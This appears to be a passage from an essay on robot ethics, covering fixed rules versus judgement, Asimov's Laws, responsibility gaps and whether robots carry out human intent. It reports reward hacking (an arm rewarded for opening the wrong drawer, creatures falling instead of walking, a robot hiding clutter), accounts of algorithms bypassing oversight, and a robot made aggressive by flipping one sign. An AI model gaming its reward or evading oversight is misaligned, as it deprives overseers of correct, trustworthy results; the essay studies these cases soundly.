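How much this matters depends on the robot's job. If a robot carries shelves around a warehouse closed to the public, its designers can get close to Hart's world of limited features by marking every aisle, putting a barcode on every shelf and keeping children and pets out. Clarke calls decisions like this robot's "structured", meaning that known procedures can settle them using well-defined data, which makes them good candidates for automation.

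Surprises will still happen, such as a bottle of oil bursting, a pigeon flying in, or a worker collapsing in an aisle, but the designers don't need a rule for each. They can have the robot stop and call a supervisor whenever something it can't identify is in its path. Stopping will often not be the best response, since the robot could have driven round the pigeon, but it will nearly always be acceptable. One exception is a fire, when a stationary robot with a loaded shelf could block an exit. The designers can add a rule that robots keep exits clear when the alarm sounds.

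The claim that any finite set of rules gives "the wrong answer" in some situation is therefore ambiguous, because "wrong" can mean either short of the best or unacceptable. The warehouse robot's rules will almost certainly give some answers that fall short of the best, but its owner has little reason to care. A few rules and a safe default may make unacceptable answers as rare as the failures people tolerate in other machines.

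A home-care robot has no default this good. If it stops while steadying its owner on the stairs, she may fall. If it calls her daughter about everything unfamiliar, the daughter will get calls all day. Suppose its designers forbid it to open the front door to strangers at night. The rule would keep out paramedics when the owner is lying on the floor. An exception for paramedics might also let in a burglar dressed as one. The designers could have the robot check with the ambulance service, but the service couldn't vouch for a neighbour who heard her shouting and came to help.

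Some fixed rules work well even in a home, and *Formalism and Rule-Scepticism* helps to identify them. Hart points out that the law can forbid killing with a fixed rule because very few things outweigh a death, and lawmakers can list most of them, such as self-defence. They can't do the same for carelessness, so they require "reasonable" care and let courts decide what that means. For example, stopping to look and listen before crossing a road is normally a trivial inconvenience for a driver, but the delay may do great harm if a man is bleeding to death in the back of the car.

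A rule that the robot must never give its owner medicine she hasn't been prescribed is like the law against killing. Good exceptions are rare, so the designers can fix the rule in advance. A rule against disturbing her unnecessarily is like the law on carelessness, because what counts as a violation depends on the circumstances. The designers will need a person or a well-trained model to judge what is worth waking her for.

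### Rules that are sometimes wrong

Even when a rule has exceptions, it may be better not to let the robot make them. Schauer says that people sometimes have to accept a bad result so that judges, officials and police officers do not have the power to change a rule whenever they think they know better. A robot, like these officials, may be wrong when it thinks it knows better.

In a hypothetical example, the medicine rule gives the wrong answer in 100 of 100,000 decisions. A robot with good judgement recognises 90 of these exceptions but also wrongly breaks the rule in 1% of the other 99,900 cases.

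| | Always follows the rule | Uses its judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Follows the rule when it shouldn't | 100 | 10 |
| Breaks the rule when it shouldn't | 0 | 999 |
| Total mistakes | 100 | 1,009 |

The robot with judgement is right 99% of the time, but it makes ten times as many mistakes as the one that always follows the rule. To make fewer, it would have to break the rule wrongly in fewer than about one in 1,100 ordinary cases. Even so, the robot should use its judgement if wrongly following the rule did more than about 11 times as much harm as wrongly breaking it. That may be true of the front door when somebody is dying behind it, but it is much less likely for unprescribed medicine.

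People can also plan around a predictable rule. An owner who knows the robot will never open the door at night can give a neighbour a key.

Designers can also amend the rules as exceptions come to light. That means accepting that no fixed set is enough, but nobody needs one set of rules to last for ever. Hart would expect lawmakers to work this way, since each new case makes them decide something they had left open. But somebody may have to get hurt before the designers learn of an exception. An amendment can also make the rules worse, as the ASIMOV Benchmark showed. Clarke warns that adapting existing software repeatedly can be at least ten times as hard as writing it afresh, and that a system's values are often scattered throughout its code rather than stored in one replaceable part. The manufacturer in Asimov's stories had a crude solution, which was to only lease its robots and withdraw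 each one after 25 years at most.

Human law has all these weaknesses and still works, because courts interpret the rules. Fuller asked Hart whether a ban on vehicles in a park would stop a group of patriots from putting a military truck there as a war memorial. Fuller thought nobody could apply the ban without considering its purpose. Hart thought the rule had a core of clear cases, though he later accepted that a legal system could use purpose to define that core. Schauer also asks who should make the exception. The best legal system may be one in which individual judges don't always try to reach the best outcome.

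This suggests that a robot should follow the rule and a person should have the authority to suspend it. This works in the warehouse, where a supervisor can answer within a minute and little is lost by waiting. At home, it works when an unfamiliar visitor arrives but not when the owner is choking. A home-care robot therefore needs some judgement of its own for emergencies, within a few limits that it may never cross.

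### What no program can check

A different argument against machine ethics comes from mathematics. In *Logical Limitations to Machine Ethics with Consequences to Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, Englert, Siebert and Ziegler (2014) imagine a villainous engineer who claims to have reformed. She has built an automatic controller for a railway switch and hands over its complete source code. A robot guard must keep her in custody if the controller could ever send a train towards people working on the track, and must release her otherwise. The code fully determines which choice is right, but no robot can work out the answer for every program she might have written.

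The proof starts from the halting problem, which is to determine whether a given program will eventually stop or run for ever.

1. Suppose a checker could always solve the halting problem.
2. Write a program, D, that takes the text of any program and asks the checker whether that program would stop if it received its own text as input. If the answer is yes, D runs for ever. If the answer is no, D stops.
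3. Give D its own text. If D stops, the checker must have answered yes, in which case D runs for ever. If D runs for ever, the checker must have answered no, in which case D stops.

Both possibilities are contradictory, so the checker cannot exist.

This extends to the railway. For any program B, the engineer can write a controller that receives a signal *n* characters long and runs B for *n* steps. If B has stopped by then, the controller sends the train towards the workers; otherwise, it keeps the train on the safe track. The controller always finishes quickly, but some signal will make it kill people if and only if B eventually stops. A guard that could tell every safe controller from every deadly one could therefore solve the halting problem, which is impossible.

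The guard could try longer and longer signals. If the controller is deadly, the guard will eventually find a signal that proves it. If the controller is safe, the guard will keep testing forever and never release the engineer.

This result is about all possible programs, and Englert and colleagues acknowledge that the difficult ones may be rare and contrived. Engineers can avoid them by writing programs that are easy to check. A switch controller with three on-off inputs has only eight input combinations, so anyone can test them all. For a larger program, engineers can limit the loops and the number of states, and write a proof of safety along with the code. Finding a proof for a program someone else wrote may be impossible, but checking a finished proof is routine because a computer only has to confirm that each step follows from earlier ones. Englert and colleagues recommend requiring manufacturers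 to supply a specification, the software, and a computer-checkable proof.

A regulator also has an easier task than the guard because it can refuse every program that comes without a proof, including some that are safe. If it refuses a safe program, the manufacturer loses a sale or rewrites its software, whereas the guard's equivalent mistake keeps an innocent person locked up. However, the proof still covers only what is in the specification.

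The theorem gives little support to the view that robots need judgement instead of rules, because a language model running on a computer is also an algorithm and can't solve the halting problem either. Englert and colleagues don't say whether people can do better.

They use the theorem to support a ban on autonomous weapons. In their military example, drones inspect the software of self-driving vehicles and attack those with malicious code. They also fear that governments will excuse a robot's war crimes as provably unavoidable. That would be a bad excuse, because the theorem shows only that any such drone must fail on some programs. It doesn't show that the drone had to fail on a particular program, or that anybody had to arm it.

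### Laws for slaves

Some critics would object to the Three Laws even if they worked perfectly. Susan Anderson (2007), in *Asimov's "three laws of robotics" and machine metaethics*, starts from Asimov's 1976 story "The Bicentennial Man", in which Andrew, a household robot, wants people to recognise him as human. Two men order him to stand on his head and talk about making him take himself apart. The Second Law seems to require him to obey, even if that destroys him.

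Anderson argues that the Laws are an unsatisfactory basis for machine ethics whether or not the robot Andrew has moral standing, meaning that his interests matter for their own sake. If he does, a rule that lets any passer-by order him to destroy himself is hard to defend. For the case where he doesn't, she borrows Kant's argument that people have no duties to animals themselves but should still treat them well because of their duties to other people. The same would apply to a robot like Andrew. Anderson concedes that the Laws strictly give people no permissions or obligations, but thinks it natural to read them as allowing people to treat robots as they like.

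Because her argument doesn't assume that robots have moral standing, it depends on the psychological claim that people who abuse humanlike machines will treat each other worse. This is more plausible for Andrew than for a boxy warehouse robot. Even if it is true, the best remedy might be a rule for people. A town could ban people from bullying robots without making the robots any less obedient.

Anderson also considers what would give a robot rights. The philosopher Tibor Machan would grant rights only to beings that can behave morally. Anderson replies that young children have rights before they have duties, so a robot might deserve protection before anyone could hold it responsible for its actions. Because a machine's status is hard to judge, she suggests starting with programs that advise people on ethical questions, which avoids the issue for now.

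Gips puts his objection more bluntly: "These are laws for slaves." He wants robots to behave "more like equals, more like ethical people". His objection is easier to defend as a claim about how robots should act than as a claim that the Laws wrong them. A decent person sometimes refuses an order that a slave would have to obey, and a robot could do the same if it can apply moral principles, whether or not it has feelings. The claim that the Laws wrong robots assumes that robots have moral standing. Gips leaves that open, listing robots with whales and fetuses among the beings that may or may not count as persons. He also leaves open whether a robot without free will could really be ethical.

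Gips gives a formula that helps to show where moral status matters. Many theories that judge actions by their results add up

Σ *w*ᵢ*p*ᵢ,

where *p*ᵢ measures how well things go for person *i* and *w*ᵢ is the weight that person receives. An egoist gives everyone else a weight of zero, an altruist gives himself zero, and a utilitarian weights everyone equally. Under the Three Laws, a robot's own survival counts only when no human safety or order is at stake. If robots have interests like ours, that is indefensible. If they have none, their weight should be zero, and the Third Law just protects their owners' property.

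Making robots behave like equals is also risky, because an equal can refuse to be corrected even if its moral judgement is poor. Gips himself imagines a philanthropist releasing thousands of robots that live as "moral saints", and wonders whether people would like the results. For robots without moral standing, it seems better to keep the duty to obey but limit who can give orders and what they can order. These limits would have protected Andrew from the two men, though he still would not have been free.

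## Does a robot's behaviour carry out human intent?

Limiting who can give a robot orders protects people only if the robot then does what those people want. It is tempting to assume that it will, since a robot is a machine and people made it. But the statement that robots only do what people intend contains three separate claims:

1. People caused the behaviour by designing, training or starting the robot.
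2. The behaviour matches what somebody meant to happen.
3. Somebody could have foreseen the behaviour and stopped it.

The claim about causes is true of every robot, because no robot would exist if people hadn't decided to build it, but either of the other two claims can be false.

*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018) describes a well-known experiment in which a programmer tried to breed virtual creatures that could walk. The programmer simulated a world with gravity and friction, and scored each creature by its average speed over the ground during ten simulated seconds. Some of them instead grew tall and rigid, and moved across the ground by falling over. The programmer caused this by choosing the score, and could have stopped the simulation at any time, but did not intend to breed creatures that fell over.

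*The responsibility gap* (Matthias, 2004) describes an accident that nobody could have prevented. A technician on Earth is driving a vehicle on Mars by remote control when a sandstorm hides the ground and the vehicle falls into a hole. The technician sent every command deliberately but couldn't see the hole. Radio signals take 20 minutes to arrive, so the technician couldn't have stopped the vehicle in time even if the hole had appeared on the screen.

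### Robots as tools

Asimov later argued that his Laws apply to every tool. A tool should be safe to use, should do its job unless that would hurt the user, and should stay intact unless its job or somebody's safety requires otherwise. A safety cut-out that switches off the power when current may be flowing through the user puts the first rule ahead of the second. The good intentions behind this behaviour are those of the engineer who built the device, not of the device itself.

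The computer scientist Joanna Bryson applies the same reasoning to robots in *Robots Should Be Slaves* (2010). She uses "slaves" to mean servants that people own, and insists that these servants should not be persons. She points out that people design, make, own and operate robots, and determine what robots do, either directly or by specifying how they learn. She concludes that responsibility should work as it does for any other tool. The operator gets the blame for damage and the credit for benefits, unless the manufacturer made the tool badly.

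Bryson worries about what organisations will do if people forget this. She describes an unstaffed railway station where a train misses its scheduled stop at six on a Sunday morning. Nobody is there to apologise or to find the passengers a taxi to the airport. The railway has saved on wages but reduced the service people can expect from it. A company that could blame its robots for accidents would gain in the same way.

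In September 2010, two British research councils held a meeting to discuss robots in the real world, and the people there, who included Bryson, Winfield and Sorell, drafted rules of their own. Boden, Bryson and colleagues (2017), in *Principles of robotics*, give five principles, which come to this:

1. Nobody should design robots solely or mainly to kill or harm people, except for national security.
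2. "Humans, not robots, are responsible agents." They should design and operate robots to comply with the law, including the law on privacy.
3. Robots are products, and their designers should make them safe and secure.
4. Designers should not use the illusion of feelings to exploit vulnerable users, who should be able to tell that a robot is a machine.
5. It should be possible to find out who is legally responsible for any robot.

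All five principles are instructions to people. The group thought the most important fault in Asimov's Laws was that they were addressed to robots as if robots were people, when only the humans who design and use robots can be subject to a law. For the fifth principle, the group suggested a register like the British one for cars, which records a keeper for each vehicle. A person injured by a robot would then know whom to approach first.

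The tool view doesn't require robots to do what people meant. Boden and colleagues expect users to make robots do things the designers did not foresee, but still hold one or more people responsible. Their principles are about who is responsible for a robot, so the falling towers are not an objection to them.

*EPSRC principles of robotics commentary on safety, robots as products, and responsibility* (Boddington, 2016) raises a better objection. If people are responsible agents and robots aren't, every robot that takes over a person's job removes a responsible agent from that job. A night carer who hears a fall and does nothing can be asked the next morning why they didn't help. If a home-care robot does nothing, the register might lead to the owner who fell, or to a daughter who was asleep in another city. Both are responsible agents, but neither was in a position to do the carer's job.

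Robin Murphy and David Woods tried to deal with this in 2009 with rules for the whole system of people and robots. The first of their three laws of responsible robotics forbids anyone to deploy a robot unless the people and the robot together meet the highest legal and professional standards of safety and ethics. The second requires a robot to respond to people as their roles demand. The third gives it enough independence to protect itself, provided it can hand over control smoothly.

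Under Murphy and Woods's first law, the safety assessment would have to account for the daughter's absence. Before installing the robot, the supplier would have to establish who would respond to an alarm at three in the morning. Murphy and Woods also wanted robots to carry recorders like the black boxes on aircraft, and complained that many still had no built-in instruction to stop when they lost their GPS signal. They had reason to doubt that good intentions were enough. In 1995 a university team set out to cross the United States in a self-driving car without getting all the necessary permissions, and the authorities stopped it in Kansas.

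### The wrong drawer

Bryson's word "determine" covers two relationships between a person and a robot. Someone who writes the rule "stop at the top of the stairs" determines what the robot does there and knows in advance what it will do. Someone who writes a scoring system for a learning robot also determines its behaviour, because a different scoring system would have produced different behaviour, but may have no idea what the robot will learn.

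*CriticHack* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2026) measured how far apart the two can be. The team wanted a robot arm to open the middle drawer of a cabinet. Writing a formula for success is difficult when a robot has only cameras, so developers increasingly use a reward model, a neural network that scores the attempt from the images and the instruction. The team used one such network, Robometer, to train a simulated arm, then ran the trained controller on a real arm. For comparison, they trained other versions on the simulator's record of whether the middle drawer had opened.

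| How the team trained the arm | Opened the middle drawer | Failed, but opened the upper drawer further |
|---|---|---|
| Before any training on scores | 10.8% | 8.3% |
| Robometer's scores | 17.5% | 24.2% |
| The simulator's record | 20.0% | 10.0% |

Each row covers 120 trials on the real arm. Training with Robometer made the arm better at the task but also nearly tripled how often it opened the wrong drawer.

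Robometer passed the two checks developers usually run on a reward model. The task success rate went up, and the model scored a random success from the simulated arm above a random failure 85% of the time. But most failures were fumbles that moved nothing, which are easy to score low. When the arm had failed by opening the upper drawer, Robometer scored the success higher only 54% of the time, barely above the 50% expected by chance.

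The arithmetic of training explains the rest. If training is not allowed to move the arm too far from its original behaviour, the ideal result multiplies the share of each outcome by

e^(*r*/*β*)

and then rescales the shares to add up to 100%. Here *r* is the outcome's score, and a larger *β* keeps the arm closer to what it did before. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the arm begins with 15% successes, 10% wrong drawers and 75% fumbles. Robometer gives 0.8 to an open drawer of either kind and 0.2 to a fumble, and *β* is 0.6. Successes and wrong drawers then each gain a factor of about 2.7 over fumbles, and the new shares are 29%, 19% and 52%. Both kinds of open drawer have nearly doubled at the expense of the fumbles. A developer who looks only at the success rate will be pleased.

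In a second task, the simulated arm had to put a red cube on a wooden block, with a decoy cube nearby. Before training, Luo and colleagues predicted that Robometer would cause trouble in only one of three arrangements of the cubes. The share of attempts that stacked the decoy rose from 20% to 69% in that arrangement and didn't rise in the other two.

To fix this, they redrew each image with every object that the instruction didn't mention back in its original place, and had Robometer score the altered images. Robometer then gave no reward for opening the upper drawer. An arm trained this way opened the correct drawer in 18.3% of trials and the wrong one in 10.8%.

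People caused the wrong-drawer habit without intending it. Before this work was published, a careful developer who ran the two standard checks would have had no warning of it. The new check uses only the attempts the arm makes before training. It gave the right prediction in all nine of the team's studies, so a developer who skips it now has less excuse for not foreseeing such a habit.

*AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu et al., 2026) collects 26 first-hand accounts of similarly surprising behaviour from across machine learning, including algorithms "bypassing human oversight on physical manipulation tasks". It also describes a hypothetical cleaning robot that must minimise visible clutter and hides things under tables and in the wrong cabinets. Anecdotes can't establish how often this happens, because people rarely write up robots that behave as intended, but they do show that it happens to experts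 who are paying attention.

### The responsibility gap

Matthias thought that learning machines would cause some harms for which nobody is responsible. In his view, people are responsible only for what they control, and control requires knowing the relevant facts and being able to choose otherwise. The manufacturer of an ordinary machine transfers control to the operator through the manual. If the machine does what the manual describes, the operator is responsible for the result, and if it doesn't, the manufacturer is. This arrangement fails when a machine keeps learning after the sale, because the manufacturer can no longer predict what it will do or describe its behaviour to the operator in the manual.

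One of Matthias's examples is a hypothetical improved version of AIBO, the robot dog that Sony began selling in 1999. It can adjust its own walk and learns that galloping saves its battery. While galloping round the apartment, it runs into a small child and injures him. Sony never programmed a gallop, and the parents had no reason to expect one. Matthias thought we must either stop using such machines, which he considered unrealistic, or accept a "responsibility gap" that traditional ideas about responsibility can't close.

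Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, made the problem as hard as possible. An aircraft under the control of an artificial intelligence deliberately bombs soldiers who have laid down their weapons. It has made no mistake about the target and has reasons for attacking, such as the cost of guarding prisoners. Sparrow considers three candidates for the blame:

- The programmers may have warned the army that the system could attack the wrong people. And if it really makes its own choices, blaming them is like blaming parents for what their children do after leaving home.
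- The commanding officer ordered the mission but didn't choose the target, so punishing the officer means punishing someone for a decision that the machine made.
- The machine can't be punished, because punishment has to make the offender suffer, and nobody knows how to do that to a machine.

He compares such weapons with child soldiers, who act too independently for their commanders to fully control but understand too little to deserve punishment. Since a just war requires somebody to be responsible for each death, he concludes that armies should not use these weapons.

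Sparrow's argument depends on a very capable machine, with something like beliefs and values that it can revise. He accepts that the autonomous weapons of his own time were more like long-range artillery, whose shells sometimes land in the wrong place. An officer who fires artillery accepts that risk and is responsible for the result. Most robots in use are much closer to the artillery shell than to the vengeful aircraft, so by Sparrow's reasoning they leave no gap in responsibility.

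The robot dog doesn't leave much of one either. Although nobody could have predicted a gallop, any engineer could have foreseen that a robot free to change how it walks might sometimes move too fast near a child. A limit on its speed near people would have ruled out the gallop and every other fast gait it might find. Murphy and Woods say of robots in general that disturbances are practically certain, though their details may be unpredictable, so designers can't excuse themselves by saying that a particular one was a surprise. The excuse works only when the whole kind of error was new, as the wrong-drawer habit arguably was.

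Kiener (2024), in *AI and Responsibility*, argues that even then people have something to answer for. He imagines a lorry driver who, through pure bad luck, runs over a child. The driver did nothing wrong and doesn't deserve blame. But if he told the parents that it had nothing to do with him, they would be right to be appalled. Kiener thinks he owes them an account of what happened and an assurance that he took care. In his view, a person must answer for a harm if two conditions hold:

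- The person caused it.
- The person had a duty to guard against harm of that kind.

If software had been driving instead, the engineers who wrote it, the team that tested it, the officials who checked it against the standards and the people who designed its warnings might all have helped to cause the death, and might all have had a duty to guard against it. Kiener concludes that the difficulty is dealing with so many responsible people, not a shortage of them.

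Matthias and Sparrow were looking for someone who could fairly be blamed or punished, whereas Kiener identifies people who owe an explanation. I think his approach is more useful for most accidents, because explanations help engineers prevent the next one. But parents who want to know whose fault an accident was may hear many sincere explanations and still not find anyone to blame.

Champagne and Tonkens, in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, suggest that a person of sufficiently high standing could sign a "blank check", accepting responsibility for whatever the robots do. This partly answers Sparrow's complaint, since it is less unfair to punish an officer who volunteered. It also gives the officer a strong reason to ask about testing before signing, but no more control over the aircraft.

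### One line of code

In *The Dark Side of Ethical Robots*, Vanderelst and Winfield (2018) asked what would happen if somebody tampered with an ethical robot like the one they had built the year before. They again used two Nao humanoids, with the red one standing in for a human. The robots played a version of the shell game, in which a player guesses which cup hides a ball, but with two marked spots on the floor instead of cups. The blue robot knew which spot was the right one, but the red robot had to guess.

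The blue robot had five options. It could do nothing, walk to either spot, or stay where it was and point to either spot. As in the earlier experiments, it simulated each option and scored the results, this time for desirability. The simulation assumed that the red robot would trust any advice it received. The team then changed the one line of code that calculated desirability:

| What the score favoured | Red robot heads for the right spot | Red robot heads for the wrong spot |
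|---|---|---|
| A good result for the human | Does nothing | Points to the right spot |
| A good result for itself | Goes to the right spot and blocks the human | Goes to the right spot and leaves the human to lose |
| A bad result for the human | Points to the wrong spot | Does nothing |

The only change needed to turn the helpful robot into the aggressive one was a minus sign in front of the score. The ability to predict what people will do and what would be good for them is equally useful for helping and hurting them.

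Vanderelst and Winfield take this as support for the view that robots are tools and that people must be responsible for them. The experiment does support that view, since the helpful robot had no good character that could resist the edit, and all three versions did exactly what their programmers wanted. But it also shows that saying a robot carries out human intent offers little reassurance, because the human may be whoever last edited the code. And if a programmer typed the minus sign by accident, as in Carey's example of a sign error, the robot would work against its owner without anyone intending it.

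They also doubt whether anyone should put ethical rules into safety-critical robots such as driverless cars. A dishonest manufacturer might adjust the rules for profit, a user might choose bad settings, or a hacker might reverse the rules of an entire fleet. Encryption and a check with a secure server before the rules take effect would help, but neither would stop someone who had stolen the keys. They argue that a robot with explicit ethics is uniquely vulnerable because a few rules govern so much of its behaviour.

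I'm not convinced that this risk is unique to ethical robots. A car with no ethical layer still has a planner that scores collisions as bad, and a hacker could reverse that score too. The ethical robot has a more detailed model of what hurts people, so an attacker could use it to do subtler damage. That seems a good reason to guard the code closely, but a weak reason to prefer a car that can't distinguish pedestrians from other obstacles.

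### How closely people direct robots

People can direct a robot in several ways, which leave very different amounts of control to the machine. In teleoperation, a person controls the robot's movements, as bomb-disposal teams do. In remote assistance, the robot drives itself and a person responds to its requests for information, such as which lane is closed. A person may also supervise a robot by watching it and rejecting bad results, or give it a task and leave.

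Teleoperation gives a robot the least chance to depart from what somebody meant, but delay can still make it do so. A robot moving at 1 metre per second with a half-second delay travels half a metre before a command to stop takes effect. Bryson's description of a teleoperated avatar as performing "precisely the actions determined for them" by the people it represents is therefore a little too simple. Murphy and Woods add that remote operators are often tired or overloaded and work through poor displays. They also note that some robots have software that refuses a dangerous move unless the operator explicitly insists, so the machine makes some of the choices.

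Someone watching a humanoid robot fold laundry can't tell from its movements whether a trained network or a remote operator is controlling it. This matters to the owner because a remote operator is a stranger who can see her bedroom. Boden and colleagues wanted anyone who owns or interacts with a robot to be able to find out what it really is, which should include whether a person is operating it.

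Remote assistance can involve very little human direction. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a driverless car asks for help once every four hours and each request takes a minute. People then direct the car for 0.4% of the time, and one assistant could in principle look after 240 cars. In practice the requests won't be evenly spaced. If seven cars with the same software reach the same confusing roadworks at the same time, the last will wait six minutes for help. A car also has to detect that it needs help, which Waymo's cars may not have done in some of the incidents that preceded California's freeway ban.

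Two projects from 2026 show the difference a watching person makes. In *Self-Evolving Coding Agents* (2026), a language model, mostly Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, wrote and rewrote the control code for a real robot arm. One task was to toss blocks into a bowl. There was no simulator to score the tosses, so the model relied on camera images, joint measurements and a human operator's opinion. The team tried each new version on the arm within the hour. They rejected two, one because the arm's built-in software couldn't keep up with the motion, and the other because the operator thought its high lob was worse than the earlier low thrust.

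The operator didn't tell the model how to toss a block and probably couldn't have written the code. But the finished toss carries out the operator's intent better than the arm in the wrong-drawer example carried out anyone's, because a person who knew the task's purpose had looked at the results and could reject them.

In *SEAR* (2026), AI models practised tasks on real robots for several hours. One task was to arrange lettered blocks to spell SEAR. Claude Opus did this once, after 2.9 hours. By 4.3 hours the S was off the table, and at 5.4 hours the model was still trying to spell the word without it. In another task, setting cups upright, a cup left the table and the same model went on practising with the remaining two. A person in the room could have put either object back.

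Long practice could also go well. GPT-6 Astra first spelled the word after 6.4 hours, then succeeded on all of its last seven scored attempts. Claude Fable stacked blocks into a tower 310 millimetres high, then settled into building towers and knocking them down. That might be a sensible way to get more practice or a loop that nobody wanted. The behaviour alone doesn't show which, so a supervisor would have to decide that and whether to let it continue.

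### Whose intent?

Even a perfectly obedient robot can't carry out everybody's intent when people want different things. In another of Matthias's examples, a learning elevator system, meant to keep the total waiting time in an office tower as low as possible, leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, and he misses an important meeting. If the system saved a thousand other people five seconds each, it saved 83 minutes and delayed the executive by 30, so it did what the building's owner wanted at the executive's expense. The executive may never have known that the two aims could conflict. Matthias presents the delay as behaviour that the manufacturer couldn't predict, which overlooks this conflict.

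A robot's maker can also use it against its owner. The fourth UK principle is aimed at manufacturers who might sell a robot toy, wait for somebody lonely to become attached to it, and then have it appear to need expensive things. Such a toy would efficiently carry out its manufacturer's intent. Censi and colleagues' experiment with a Renault Zoe raised a milder form of the same worry, since ranking fault above the force of a crash suited the manufacturer better than the people in the cars.

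Murphy and Woods's second law could resolve some of these conflicts by tying a robot's response to the role of the person giving the order. A robot might ignore a hacker, and ask someone who exceeds their authority to have a superior confirm the request. A driverless car would go where its passenger chose, but it would stop when a patrol officer signalled, regardless of what the passenger or the company wanted.

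Bystanders are the hardest to include, because they usually have no role and give no orders. Boden and colleagues discuss a robot that watches a vulnerable person around the clock and sends the information to a hospital. They want designers to balance the medical benefit against her privacy and her right to refuse treatment. She can refuse, but her visitors are also recorded without being asked. Pedestrians likewise have no say in the penalties in a passing car's cost function. These people have to rely on the law, which is why the second UK principle makes the designer and the operator responsible for complying with it, whether or not anyone objects.

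The black box that Murphy and Woods proposed would help resolve disputes about whose wishes a robot followed. It could record which orders the robot received, which version of the software it was running and who had last changed that software. An investigator would still have to ask the people who gave the orders or changed the software what they had meant, because the box couldn't record that.
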